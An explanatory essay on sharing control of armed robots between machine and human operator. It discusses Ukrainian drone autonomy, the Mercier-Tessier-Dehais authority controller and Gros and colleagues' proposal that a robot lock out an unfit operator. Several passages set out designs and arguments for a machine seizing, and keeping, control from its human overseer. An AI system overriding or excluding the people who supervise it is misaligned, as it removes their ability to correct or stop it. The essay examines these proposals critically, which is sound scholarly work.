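# Sharing authority between an armed robot and its human operator

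## What it means to share authority over an armed robot

In authority sharing, a human operator and a robot each have defined rights to control the same machine, and those rights can change during a mission. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the robot while it works, not the commander who ordered the mission. Engineers developed the idea for aircraft and uncrewed vehicles, where a pilot and an autopilot may both act on the same controls. Some engineers and ethicists now want to extend it to armed robots. They hope that letting the operator and the robot check each other will keep lethal force within the laws of war.

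Authority sharing addresses the dangers posed by both an armed robot and its human operator. Most public worry is about the robot, which may do something terrible, so a human must be able to stop it. But people who direct weapons get tired, frightened and angry, and some of them give unlawful orders. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin proposed in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* (2012) that a robot should be able to take control from an operator in such a state. Other writers would allow the robot only to withhold fire. Still others support meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires humans to have enough information, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it.

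### What armed robots do now

Much of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it with a control stick, picked out an old car on a dirt road and waited for a red flash on his monitor, which showed that the drone had locked on. Then he let go of the stick and the drone steered itself to the car. The onboard computer flies the last 500 metres. It can recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but a person chooses which one to hit.

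The reasons for handing over that last stretch are practical. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that the vast majority of Ukrainian drones still needed a human to steer them all the way to impact, and that they crashed in a field if the pilot was too tired or shaky or the signal was jammed. The fullest account is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published the same month by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It estimates that around 10 to 20 percent of manually flown strikes succeed, compared with around 70 to 80 percent of strikes with autonomous navigation. The report draws on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, so the figures are better read as informed estimates than as trial results. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones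 in 2024 and bought 10,000 of them, out of nearly two million drones built that year.

CSIS also found that humans kept the decision to engage and could override the autonomous functions. But an override needs a working radio link, and AP (2026) reported that by April 2026 many newer systems could hold their target under jamming. If a drone does so after losing the link, the operator can no longer call it off, so locking onto the target was their last real decision.

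Ground robots leave more to the operator. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), describes how two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones that a pilot was steering from miles away. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* covers the DevDroid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun. A soldier can pilot it from as far as 15 miles away, while its software handles rough terrain. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes a robot that drove itself nearly 20 kilometres along a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand with a laser. The driving was what was new, and the account does not describe the robot choosing whom to shoot.

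Some defensive weapons select and engage targets themselves, within limits, once someone has switched them on. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome as examples. A human may watch these weapons, but reacts far more slowly than they do. The philosopher Miller (2025) adds a case from Libya, where, according to a UN report, a drone tracked and attacked fighters in 2020 without human intervention. It is hard to establish how common such attacks are because public information often leaves it unclear how much humans were involved in a given strike, as Anews, a Turkish news outlet, noted in November 2026.

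According to their makers and users, none of these weapons checks its operator. Any check is made by the human on the machine.

### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is a machine's ability to sense, decide and act towards goals that humans have set, without step-by-step instruction. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a toaster, which is merely automatic because it runs for the same time whatever bread is in it. A more autonomous toaster would sense how brown the toast was. Tessier and Dehais (2012) point out in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* that a cruise missile is also automatic, because people have made all its choices before launch.

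Tessier and Dehais define authority as a relation between two agents. Agent X has authority over a resource R, such as the steering, a camera or the gun, with respect to agent Y if X can control R to the detriment of Y. Each pair of agents who could control a resource therefore has its own authority relation, so an operator may outrank the robot over the gun while a commander outranks the operator. When one agent in a pair gains authority, the other also loses it. If the robot can take control of the gun from the operator and keep it, the operator can no longer take it back.

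Autonomy does not trade off in this way. An engineer can give a robot better eyes and a better planner and take nothing from the operator. The two properties can even come apart completely. A scouting robot might find its own way across a city and have no authority whatever over its weapon. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a fence needs very little autonomy, yet while it is switched on it has the weapon to itself. (Some theorists treat autonomy as relational too, as Tessier and Dehais acknowledge: X is autonomous with respect to Y about goal G. In robotics the word usually means the ability to manage with little supervision, and it has that sense here.)

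The engineers changed their vocabulary from autonomy to authority because autonomy concerns only the machine and so leaves out the operator's failures. A designer can grant authority to either party or withdraw it. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, complained that in most earlier studies the robot accepted the operator's inputs without evaluating them, although humans are fallible. Their list of possible conflicts includes the operator violating procedures, "deliberately or not".

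### Autonomy of means

Gros and colleagues say that robots have autonomy of means but not of ends. They contrast this with Kant's view that an autonomous being gives itself the laws it lives by and sets its own purposes. A robot receives its purposes from its operators and works out, at most, how to achieve them. Gros and colleagues doubt that anyone should want more autonomy in a weapon, since control over the robot's goals from start to finish is one of the main reasons for using it.

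They base the claim partly on the fact that robots in 2012 were not sophisticated enough to define their own goals, though a later machine might be. Miller argues for a similar conclusion on grounds that better engineering would not remove. He says a machine can aim at a target state but cannot act for the sake of an end, because it cannot recognise innocence or justice as reasons. A programmer can only supply stand-ins that a sensor can detect, such as a uniform of a certain colour, a carried weapon and the absence of other people close by. Miller doubts that any such stand-ins will track moral properties reliably. His argument depends on the premise that moral properties do not reduce to physical ones, which many philosophers reject, but the practical point about crude stand-ins holds without that premise.

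A robot with no ends of its own can still choose whom to kill, because that choice can count as a question of means. If its assigned end is to keep a road open, questions of means include which person on the road to treat as a threat, whether to shout or shoot, and how long to wait.

### The rules an attack must meet

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, bind the parties to an armed conflict and apply to autonomous weapons as they do to rifles. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anews reported that a UN weapons conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a mandate for two more years of talks but no decision on whether their outcome will be legally binding.

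Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and other military objectives. They may not attack civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military gain. Precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. Attackers also may not target fighters who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds, provided those fighters commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The soldiers who surrendered to Ukrainian robots depended on a distant pilot to see their raised hands and obey that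 rule.

These duties come from treaties and from custom, which makes up much of the law and binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) presents the Red Cross project that compiled the customary rules.

Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders to its forces on when and how to use force. They can be stricter than the law, for instance by requiring a warning shot, but they cannot make an unlawful use of force lawful.

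Miller argues that a programmer can't simply write down distinction and proportionality as rules, because applying them takes judgement at every step. He contrasts war with chess, where the board is fixed and both players know every legal move. In war, people dispute what counts as military necessity, partly on moral grounds, and the accepted interpretation of a principle shifts as weapons and tactics change.

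### Degrees of human control

How much of that judgement a human exercises depends on how the decision reaches them. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey sorts the possibilities into five levels. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on the subject, so he writes as an advocate as well as a roboticist.

| Level | Division of the task | Sharkey's verdict |
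|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human picks one | Acceptable if the human has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | The program picks a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program picks a target and a human has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program picks a target and attacks with no human involved | Unacceptable |

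Sharkey objects to level 3, even though a human still has to give approval, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People thinking quickly and automatically jump to a conclusion and then look for confirmation. They might take a man firing a rifle for an enemy and miss the wolf among his goats. Slow, deliberate thinking would catch the mistake, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. For level 4, he points to the Iraq war, in which the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

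The Ukrainian pilot who picks out a car is, in form, making a level 1 decision. But Sharkey's description of level 1 includes full awareness of the target area, and the pilot may not see enough through a small camera to have that awareness.

All five levels rely on the human as the safeguard, but even the person who deliberates at level 1 may be exhausted or enraged. The scale has no level for a machine that objects, and it doesn't specify who may move the system from one level to another during a mission. Roboticists call it adjustable autonomy when the operator chooses the robot's operating mode and adaptive autonomy when the robot chooses it. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) credits these terms to Goodrich and colleagues.

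Under adjustable autonomy, a slow or mistaken operator makes the whole system perform worse. Adaptive autonomy can react faster, but Tessier and Dehais note that the operator then cannot step in at will, even after seeing the robot go wrong. A mixed arrangement lets either side start a change, and Tessier and Dehais think it is the most promising of the three if designers tune it well. It also raises the question of who has priority when the human and the machine disagree, which they complain earlier designers had left unanswered.

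### A patrol, a crowd and an order to fire

Gros and colleagues planned to test that question in two simulated battlefield scenarios. People would throw rocks or plant explosives, and the experimenters would induce the operator to behave immorally. A single case can combine the two threats.

An army sends a tracked robot with a machine gun along a village road, an hour ahead of a supply convoy. Its operator sits in a bunker ten kilometres away. He has not slept for two nights, and last week a bomb on this road killed a friend of his. About thirty villagers, a few of them boys, come out and throw stones at the robot. The stones dent its casing and crack one of its cameras, but no soldier is close enough to be hurt. Behind the crowd, a man with a bag kneels by a culvert. He may be planting a bomb or clearing a drain. The robot's software includes the rules of engagement, which permit fire only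 at someone who poses an immediate threat to life, and only after a warning if there is time for one. The operator orders the robot to fire on the stone-throwers.

The order breaks the rules of engagement. It very probably also breaks the rule of distinction, since throwing stones at an unoccupied machine is at best a weak case of taking a direct part in hostilities. Planting a bomb would be a strong case, but nobody has yet verified what the man is doing, and thirty people stand between him and the gun.

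The robot's designers could have built it to respond in any of these ways:

- Obey. The robot fires, and the operator's authority stays whole.
- Warn. The robot displays the rule that the order appears to break and asks for confirmation. If the operator repeats the order, it fires.
- Refuse. The gun stays silent whatever the operator repeats, but he still has the steering and the cameras, and what to do about the man at the culvert remains his decision.
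- Pass the decision to another human. The robot holds fire and sends the order and the video to a second operator or to the commander, who then decides.
- Take control. The robot locks the operator out of the gun and the steering, and its own software determines what happens next, both to the crowd and to the man with the bag.

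## How a control system can divide and transfer authority

Each of those five responses gives the robot different rights over the gun. To build any of them, engineers need a precise way to state who may control what, and a procedure for changing those rights during a mission. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes both for an unarmed ground robot with a remote operator. Software on board the robot, called the authority controller, detects conflicts between the robot and the operator and resolves them, if necessary by changing who has priority.

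### The plan as a graph of resources

The controller starts from the robot's current plan. A planning program turns the mission into a list of tasks, each with preconditions and effects. Driving to a waypoint, for example, requires enough energy, a known position, control of the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. Its effect is that the robot is at the waypoint. When a precondition of one task matches an effect of an earlier task, the software links the two, producing a graph in which each arrow means that one item needs another.

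Mercier and colleagues call everything in the graph a resource, including sensors, steering and battery energy as well as tasks, goals, constraints, information and the operator's commands. In the driving example, the goal of reaching the waypoint needs the driving task, which in turn needs the energy, the position, the steering and the safety distance. If one of these disappears, everything that needs it is disrupted. The software can therefore handle a broken rule in the same way as a flat battery, because the driving task needs the safety distance just as it needs energy.

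Mercier, Tessier and Dehais give a longer French account of the same work in *Détection et résolution de conflits d’autorité dans un système homme-robot*. They model each resource as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to mark what is currently true, for instance that the steering exists and that the driving task is using it. Every resource has the same diagram, so the designers could examine the states it can reach and identify in advance the ones that mean something has gone wrong.

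The links between resources also differ in type. A task may need a resource only to start, so that losing it later makes no difference, or it may need the resource the whole time it is running. Each link records whether the robot or the operator created it, which determines whose rights apply.

### Access, preemption and guarantee

An agent can hold three rights over a resource, each stronger than the one before. With access, the agent may use the resource for a goal, but has to wait if the other agent already has it. With preemption, it may take the resource from the other agent whenever it needs to. With a control guarantee, it can be sure the other agent won't take the resource away.

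A designer doesn't grant the guarantee separately. An agent has it whenever the other agent lacks preemption. That leaves six possible states for each resource that the robot and the operator might both want:

| Robot's right | Operator's right | What happens if both want the resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | Preemption | Only the operator can use it |
| Access | Preemption | The operator can take it from the robot, and the robot must wait |
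| Access | Access | Whoever has it keeps it until finished |
| Preemption | Preemption | Each can take it from the other, indefinitely |
| Preemption | Access | The robot can take it from the operator, and the operator must wait |
| Preemption | None | Only the robot can use it |

Mercier and colleagues call mutual access "cooperation" and mutual preemption "competition". They warn that mutual preemption makes the system inefficient or even dangerous, since the robot and the operator can keep taking control back from each other. Tessier and Dehais give the example of a robot that turned for home with a failing battery while its operator kept trying to steer it around a target. They regard every state except mutual access as a potential conflict. But mutual access fails if whoever has the resource never releases it, for example because the operator has collapsed over the joystick.

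### Conflicts and how the controller resolves them

The controller reacts when a resource enters one of two undesired states, since unequal rights don't cause problems by themselves. In a destruction conflict, a task is using a resource that no longer exists, because hardware has failed, a task has gone wrong or someone has broken a constraint. In a preemption conflict, two tasks are using a resource that only one can use at a time.

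The controller first traces which other resources depend on the affected one and collects the rights that each agent has over them. Then it asks the planning program for a way out, in this order:

1. Find a new plan that keeps every goal and leaves all rights as they are. The robot can't remove a resource that the operator is using unless it already has preemption. It can, however, send the operator a message, which counts as an action like any other.
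2. If no such plan exists, change the rights. The software may alter them for the resource in conflict, or for any other available resource that would make a plan possible.
3. If that fails too, give up one or more goals.

Mercier and colleagues illustrate the procedure with steering. The robot is driving itself to a waypoint. It has a right of access to the steering, and the operator has a right of preemption. She takes the joystick without warning, and the robot has no information about her reasons or her destination. The software adds her driving task to the graph. Both tasks now use the steering, which creates a preemption conflict. Her task gets priority because her right is stronger, so the robot needs a new plan. It can let her drive and continue to the waypoint when she releases the joystick, without any change to either's rights.

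Then she drives too close to an obstacle. The safety distance disappears while the plan still needs it, which is a destruction conflict. The robot could restore the distance by steering away, but it has no right to take the steering from her. So the controller raises the robot's right from access to preemption, then lowers hers from preemption to access. An emergency driving task takes over the steering. This task can run without a safe distance because its purpose is to produce one.

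Once the robot is clear of the obstacle, it releases the steering and the operator can drive again. The workshop paper describes the robot's extra authority as temporary, but in the French article Mercier and colleagues specify that the changed rights stay in force. The robot can then take the steering from the operator at any moment, and she can no longer take it from the robot. They don't describe any step that would restore her earlier priority.

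The steering example is a worked illustration. Mercier and colleagues ran the controller with human operators to test whether a message on the screen would persuade them to hand back control. They postponed testing whether the robot could adapt its plan when an operator unexpectedly took control, or take authority itself when an operator failed to act.

### A hypothetical application to a gun

The following application to the robot on the village road is hypothetical and does not come from Mercier and colleagues. Suppose that firing the gun involves four resources: the sensor (the camera and where it points), the aim (where the barrel points), the release (the trigger) and the abort (a switch that blocks the gun for as long as either agent holds it down). Only one agent at a time can use the sensor, the aim or the release, but both can hold down the abort switch at once, and neither can override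 the other's hold.

Designers could assign the rights in many ways. Five of them are below, with the robot's right first and the operator's second.

| Arrangement | Sensor | Aim | Release | Abort | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Access / preemption | Access / preemption | None / preemption | Operator only | Neither start nor stop a shot |
| Veto only | Access / preemption | Access / preemption | None / preemption | Both | Stop any shot but start none |
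| Delegated fire | Access / preemption | Access / preemption | Access / preemption | Both | Fire while the operator isn't using the trigger |
| Takeover with operator abort | Preemption / access | Preemption / access | Preemption / access | Both | Take the gun and fire, unless the operator blocks it |
| Full takeover | Preemption / none | Preemption / none | Preemption / none | Robot only | Fire or hold fire with no human check |

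If the robot is to have only a veto over firing, it must have no access to the trigger. Even the weakest access right would let it fire whenever the operator wasn't using the trigger. The operator's right to preempt the robot would be little help, because a shot can't be undone the way a turn can be interrupted by taking back the steering wheel.

Giving the robot control of the aim also carries a risk. A robot with preemption over the aim could swing the barrel away from the stone-throwers to prevent a shot at them. But if the operator pulled the trigger at that moment, the robot's software would have determined who was in the line of fire. Under a strict veto, the operator therefore keeps control of the aim, and the robot can stop the shot only with the abort switch.

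If jamming cuts the operator's radio link, takeover with operator abort becomes full takeover, unless the gun needs a live signal from the operator to fire.

Timing the controller's reaction is harder with a gun than with steering. In the steering example, the controller reacts after the operator has broken a constraint, which works because coming too close to an obstacle is not yet a collision. With a rule against shooting people who pose no threat, the controller would react too late if the software registered a breach only when the gun fired. Designers would need a constraint that, like the safety distance, is broken before any harm occurs, such as a ban on selecting a target before anyone has verified it.

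They would also have to choose the right type of link. If the link requires a verified target only at the start of the attack, it won't make the software stop when the man at the culvert stands up with a handful of wet leaves. To meet the duty to call off an attack on a target that turns out to be unlawful, they would need a link that requires a verified target until the shot is fired.

The order of the three steps causes another difficulty. In the French article, the goals that the first step must preserve include those that the operator set and the robot has no authority to change. An order to fire on the stone-throwers would be such a goal. The driver in the steering example could still reach her destination by another route, but shooting the crowd would be unlawful whoever controlled the gun. Changing the rights can't reconcile the order with the rules of engagement, so one of them must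 be dropped. Mercier and colleagues provide no ranking to determine which.

Their procedure also tries changing rights before it gives up any goal. That order suits a robot that should finish its journey, but on an armed robot the software would try to take control from the operator before abandoning the patrol. Anyone who wanted humans to keep authority over force would probably reverse the two steps, so that the robot backed away and left the convoy to wait.

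### Why the scheme has no levels of autonomy

Engineers more often divide control by levels. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for undersea robots in 1978, and many other scales followed. Mercier and colleagues object that a level fixes in advance who does what, so the roles can't change unless the level does. A handful of levels can't cover the variety of situations a robot meets on a mission. Tessier and Dehais add that the scales have no rules for switching between levels, and that they are either too abstract to use or tailored to one system.

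Treating the five arrangements for the gun as levels illustrates the objection. Suppose a stone cracks the robot's main camera and the robot needs to turn a second camera to see where it is going. If rights are attached to each resource, the controller can give the robot priority over the second camera without changing anything else. A controller that uses levels would have to choose the nearest one that gives the robot this priority, and that level also gives it priority over the trigger.

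Engineers still use levels of autonomy. *Hector UI* (2025) describes a three-level interface for rescue robots, ranging from direct control to supervision of an autonomous mission that the operator can pause or stop at any time. *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, also has three levels. Its robots work autonomously whenever they can and drop to a lower level when they need help.

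An advantage of levels is that people can remember them. Four resources with six possible states each give 1,296 combinations, and an operator who loses track of the current one may try to use a right he no longer has. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) proposes that an interface should show how the human and the robot currently share control and which changes are available, partly to reduce such confusion. A system without levels would especially need this display. Mercier and colleagues acknowledged that their operator interface still needed work.

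### Who may change the rights

The scheme's largest gap is its lack of criteria that justify giving an agent more authority or taking some away. Mercier and colleagues call these criteria meta-authority and left them to future experiments. The steering example assumes that a breach of the safety distance is enough to give the robot priority, but it offers no general rule for other constraints.

In this design, the controller that changes the rights is part of the robot, so a guarantee protects the operator against the robot only until the software has to remove it to make a plan work. Similarly, a robot given only a veto over the gun in the initial table has more than a veto if the controller can grant it access to the trigger during the mission. For the veto to be reliable, a person would have to fix some rights before the mission that the onboard software couldn't alter. That person would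 also have to decide whether anyone, such as the commander, could override the robot's refusal by withdrawing its access to the abort switch.

Gros and colleagues suggested a contract as the criterion for transferring authority. Its clauses would come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and an agent that violated them would lose authority. The contract would bind both the robot and the operator, and each would monitor the other. But Gros and colleagues also wanted authority to go to the operator when the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, with the robot supplying information and acting as an "ethical handrail". One of their examples of conflicting rules is a soldier who is ordered to spare civilians and to neutralise anyone armed, and then meets an armed civilian.

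A breach moves authority away from the operator and a dilemma moves it towards him, but a breach and a dilemma can look alike. An operator who fires on the man at the culvert may believe he is resolving a dilemma, while the software classes the same act as a violation. The roboticist Chatila (2015) called on researchers to define the conditions for a robot to take over, and in the same list recommended that robots not take complex decisions involving judgement. Deciding whether an operator has broken the rule of proportionality is surely one of those decisions.

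Several recent papers avoid the problem by giving the human priority from the outset. *Flip Co-op* (2025) treats transfers of control as moves in a cooperative game. Its mathematics comes from models of two opponents who repeatedly seize a system from each other, which closely resembles mutual preemption. *Flip-Team* (2026) derives the best times to switch control when the two sides have unequal authority and the human can always override the machine.

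*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a rule based on costs. The machine keeps control as long as the benefit of switching to the human is below H/p, where H is a cost and p is the human's propensity to override. In an invented example where H is 2, the machine keeps control until the benefit reaches 4 if the operator is alert (p = 0.5), or 20 if the operator is tired or overly trusting (p = 0.1). Fatigue therefore leaves the machine in charge for longer, even when it is performing badly.

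Other engineers have abandoned switching. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a shift towards continuous arbitration, in which software smoothly adjusts the shares of control as conditions change. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) gives the human most of the control over strategy and the robot most of the control over fine movements, and blends their control in between. Blending might suit aiming a gun, because the software could steady a shaky hand. It can't apply to the trigger, because the gun either fires or it doesn't.

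*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* stays closer to the original idea. Its switching software decides whether the operator or the robot should drive, using information about the operator's state and intentions and a ranking of how critical different circumstances are. Its developers tested it in a simulated disaster response. Such a ranking is one way to fill the gap in meta-authority, though someone still has to create it.

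*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on software agents, argues that agents should still respect the limits a user has chosen as they become more autonomous. When the human is in control, the cost-based switching rule goes further by letting the machine take over only if both agree. Under this rule, the robot on the village road could not take control of the gun without the consent of the man who had ordered it to fire on the crowd.

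## The view that the robot should take over from an unfit operator

If authority can pass between the robot and its operator only when both agree, the operator can keep control of the weapon however bad his orders are. To prevent this, Gros and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the robot could remove an unfit or rule-breaking operator without his consent, and that the operator could likewise take authority from the robot.

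Gros and colleagues, like Mercier and colleagues, complain that designers often neglect the operator's own failures. If the operator is the last safeguard, no other safeguard remains when he fails. Gros and colleagues would therefore treat the operator and the robot as a pair that must follow the rules together, with each correcting the other.

The idea is attractive because people and robots tend to go wrong in different ways. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote in a chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, that soldiers get angry and frightened, and that under stress they fit new information to what they already believe. This habit may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. But it may not understand what it is looking at. Gros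 and colleagues concede that robots lack the skill to analyse their surroundings precisely.

If a shot required both the operator and the robot to agree, the pair would fire wrongly less often than either would alone. Suppose that, when civilians are in view, the operator would wrongly fire in 2 cases out of 100 and the robot in 5. If their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly fire in only 1 case out of 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05). Real errors would overlap more than that, since a blurred picture can mislead both, so the gain would be smaller. The pair would also hold back more often when a shot was lawful and necessary.

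### Evidence that soldiers break the rules

Gros and colleagues give no figures for how often operators misbehave. The main evidence comes from the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Teams, which surveyed troops in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) was the first survey in the series to ask about battlefield ethics. It collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

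Wood (2007) reported in *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* adds that 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Arkin suggested that a robot working alongside soldiers could address this last problem, without being given any authority, by recording and reporting violations. Its presence alone might deter some violations.

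The next survey, the U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), concentrates on what soldiers reported doing because, as the survey team acknowledged, opinions are a poor guide to conduct. In autumn 2007 the team collected 2,279 anonymous questionnaires from soldiers and used 2,195 of them for its comparison with 2006. The percentages below are estimates for a typical respondent, a male junior soldier nine months into his deployment.

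| Behaviour reported at least once | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Members of the unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Members of the unit "ignored" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 5.7% | 4.3% |

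Only the fall in "modifying" the rules of engagement was statistically significant.

The same survey links misconduct to mental health. Among soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress, 48.4 percent reported insulting noncombatants and 19.1 percent reported needlessly damaging property, compared with 26.5 and 9.9 percent of the others. The link remained after the team allowed for how much time soldiers spent outside their bases. *Walter Reed Army Institute of Research Contributions During Operations Iraqi Freedom*, by Hoge, Adler and colleagues, lists mental health problems and frequent combat among the factors associated with mistreatment of noncombatants in the yearly surveys.

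These results support the premise that people under strain break rules more often, but they are much weaker evidence for taking authority from a particular person, because about four in five of the soldiers who screened positive reported no needless damage to property. Strain also may not be the best warning sign. In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) tested whether aggression, particular combat experiences and post-traumatic stress disorder were each independently linked to misconduct, and found such a link for aggression (coefficient 0.30). Gros and colleagues' examples of operator states don't include anger or aggression, and an operator who is rested and looks calm may still be hostile to the people on his screen.

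The surveys also relied on soldiers' reports about themselves and their units, and nobody had validated the ethics questions. Local medical staff and commanders chose who took part, so the sample wasn't random, and it came mainly from combat brigades. The survey team warned that its results did not represent the roughly 138,000 US soldiers then in Iraq.

The survey's largest limitation for armed robots is that its respondents were ground troops. A remote operator can't kick anyone, and the people he sees can't physically endanger him. This distance may make him calmer or make those people seem less real to him. Only the two questions about rules of engagement cover conduct he could easily repeat from a bunker, and neither measures the number of unlawful shootings.

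### When the robot would take over

Gros and colleagues describe four kinds of trigger for the robot to take authority from its operator. The first is neglect of a task, such as bringing the robot back to base before the fuel runs out. The second is operator actions that depart from the mission plan and may be dangerous. The third is the operator's condition, such as tiredness, stress or attentional blindness, in which a person concentrates so hard on one thing that he misses another in plain view. The fourth is a breach, or an expected breach, of the rules agreed for the mission.

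Takeover seems easy to accept in the fuel example because a gauge shows the problem, the operator would probably agree once he noticed it, and driving home harms nobody. But the same condition for takeover, that the operator has neglected a task, could apply to the gun. If the plan calls for the robot to fire on anyone approaching a checkpoint and the operator doesn't fire, he has neglected a task. He may have frozen, or he may have seen that the person was a child, and software that registers only the missing shot can't distinguish the two.

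Departing from the plan is also an ambiguous sign that an operator is unfit, since good operators change plans when the situation changes. Gros and colleagues add that the departure may be dangerous. Counting only dangerous departures would give the robot fewer grounds for taking over, but it would have to assess danger.

A trigger based on the operator's condition allows the robot to act before he has done anything wrong. That is its advantage, because after an unlawful shot it is too late. It is also what makes the trigger hard to set. In the 2007 survey, soldiers averaged 5.6 hours of sleep a day, which the survey team considered well short of what they needed to perform at their best. A robot that took over from every tired operator would take over from the average soldier. (Whether sensors can detect stress or fixation at all is a further problem.)

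A breach of the rules is the most defensible ground for the robot to take over, because it depends on what the operator does, and he can know the rules in advance.

### The contract between operator and robot

The contract that Gros and colleagues propose is meant to supply that standard. Its clauses come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. They take the idea of a contract from Rousseau and Rawls, who used an imagined agreement to explain why people should accept common rules. A robot can't agree to anything, so in practice a military authority would write the clauses and impose them on both the robot and its operator.

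The contract does more than take authority from an agent that has broken it. Each agent must also, if possible, take authority when doing so can prevent a violation. For a weapon, this duty to prevent matters more than the penalty. If the operator aims at a civilian, the robot has to act before he fires. The duty applies equally to an operator who sees the robot aim at a civilian. (The contract also assigns blame for accidents, a separate use of the same clauses.)

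The best argument for such a contract is that an operator could accept it while he was rested and calm. A soldier who knows that grief or exhaustion might affect him has reason to want a check in place beforehand. The takeover would then go against his wishes at the time but follow terms he had accepted earlier.

However, the contract does not cover all the triggers. An exhausted operator whose orders are all lawful has broken no rule of war. The authority that wrote the contract would have to add a clause on fitness, such as a limit on hours at the controls. Gros and colleagues also don't explain how an agent that has lost authority can get it back. Without a rule for that, one mistaken reading of the operator's behaviour could exclude him for the rest of the mission.

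Excluding the operator also undermines the mutual monitoring. An operator who has lost all rights over the gun can still watch the robot but can no longer stop it from firing on a civilian. For the contract to work in both directions, he would need to keep at least the abort switch after a takeover.

The robot and its operator can also each find the other at fault. Suppose the operator orders a shot at a man he believes is about to kill someone, but the robot's software classes the man as a civilian. The robot then has a duty to take authority from the operator. The operator may think the robot is failing to follow the rules of engagement, so he has a duty to take authority back. Because each party judges the other, the result could be the endless seizing and reseizing of control that Mercier and colleagues warned against. Someone outside the pair has to settle the dispute, as a court can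 when people disagree about who broke a contract.

### Holding fire, moving away and firing

Gros and colleagues speak of the robot "taking authority" without separating three things it might then do: withhold fire, drive itself elsewhere, or use force on its own judgement. The case for takeover is strongest for withholding fire, weaker for driving elsewhere, and weakest for using force.

Withholding fire has the best support. It directly prevents the unlawful shot, and if the robot is wrong, a human can usually still order the shot later. The exception is when someone is about to die and only the robot's gun can prevent it. Wrongly withholding fire could then let that person die, but the robot would at least not have chosen anyone to kill.

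Moving away is also easy to defend in the fuel example, because a commander can send the robot out again after it returns to base with a low tank. But leaving may deprive soldiers of cover, and steering can itself be lethal. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) describes a failing drone that has to crash either on a military outpost where the operator has relatives or on a small village. The operator has a personal reason to choose the village, so there is some case for taking the decision from him. But the paper, which Tessier co-wrote, leaves open whether the machine may take over or should explain the conflict and negotiate.

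The operator's unfitness is a reason to replace him, but letting the robot fire requires a further argument that the robot is a fit replacement. A second operator or the commander might be better. Complying with the laws of war does not normally require the robot to shoot either, because distinction, proportionality and precaution only restrict attacks. If the operator is about to break one of these rules, blocking his shot is enough.

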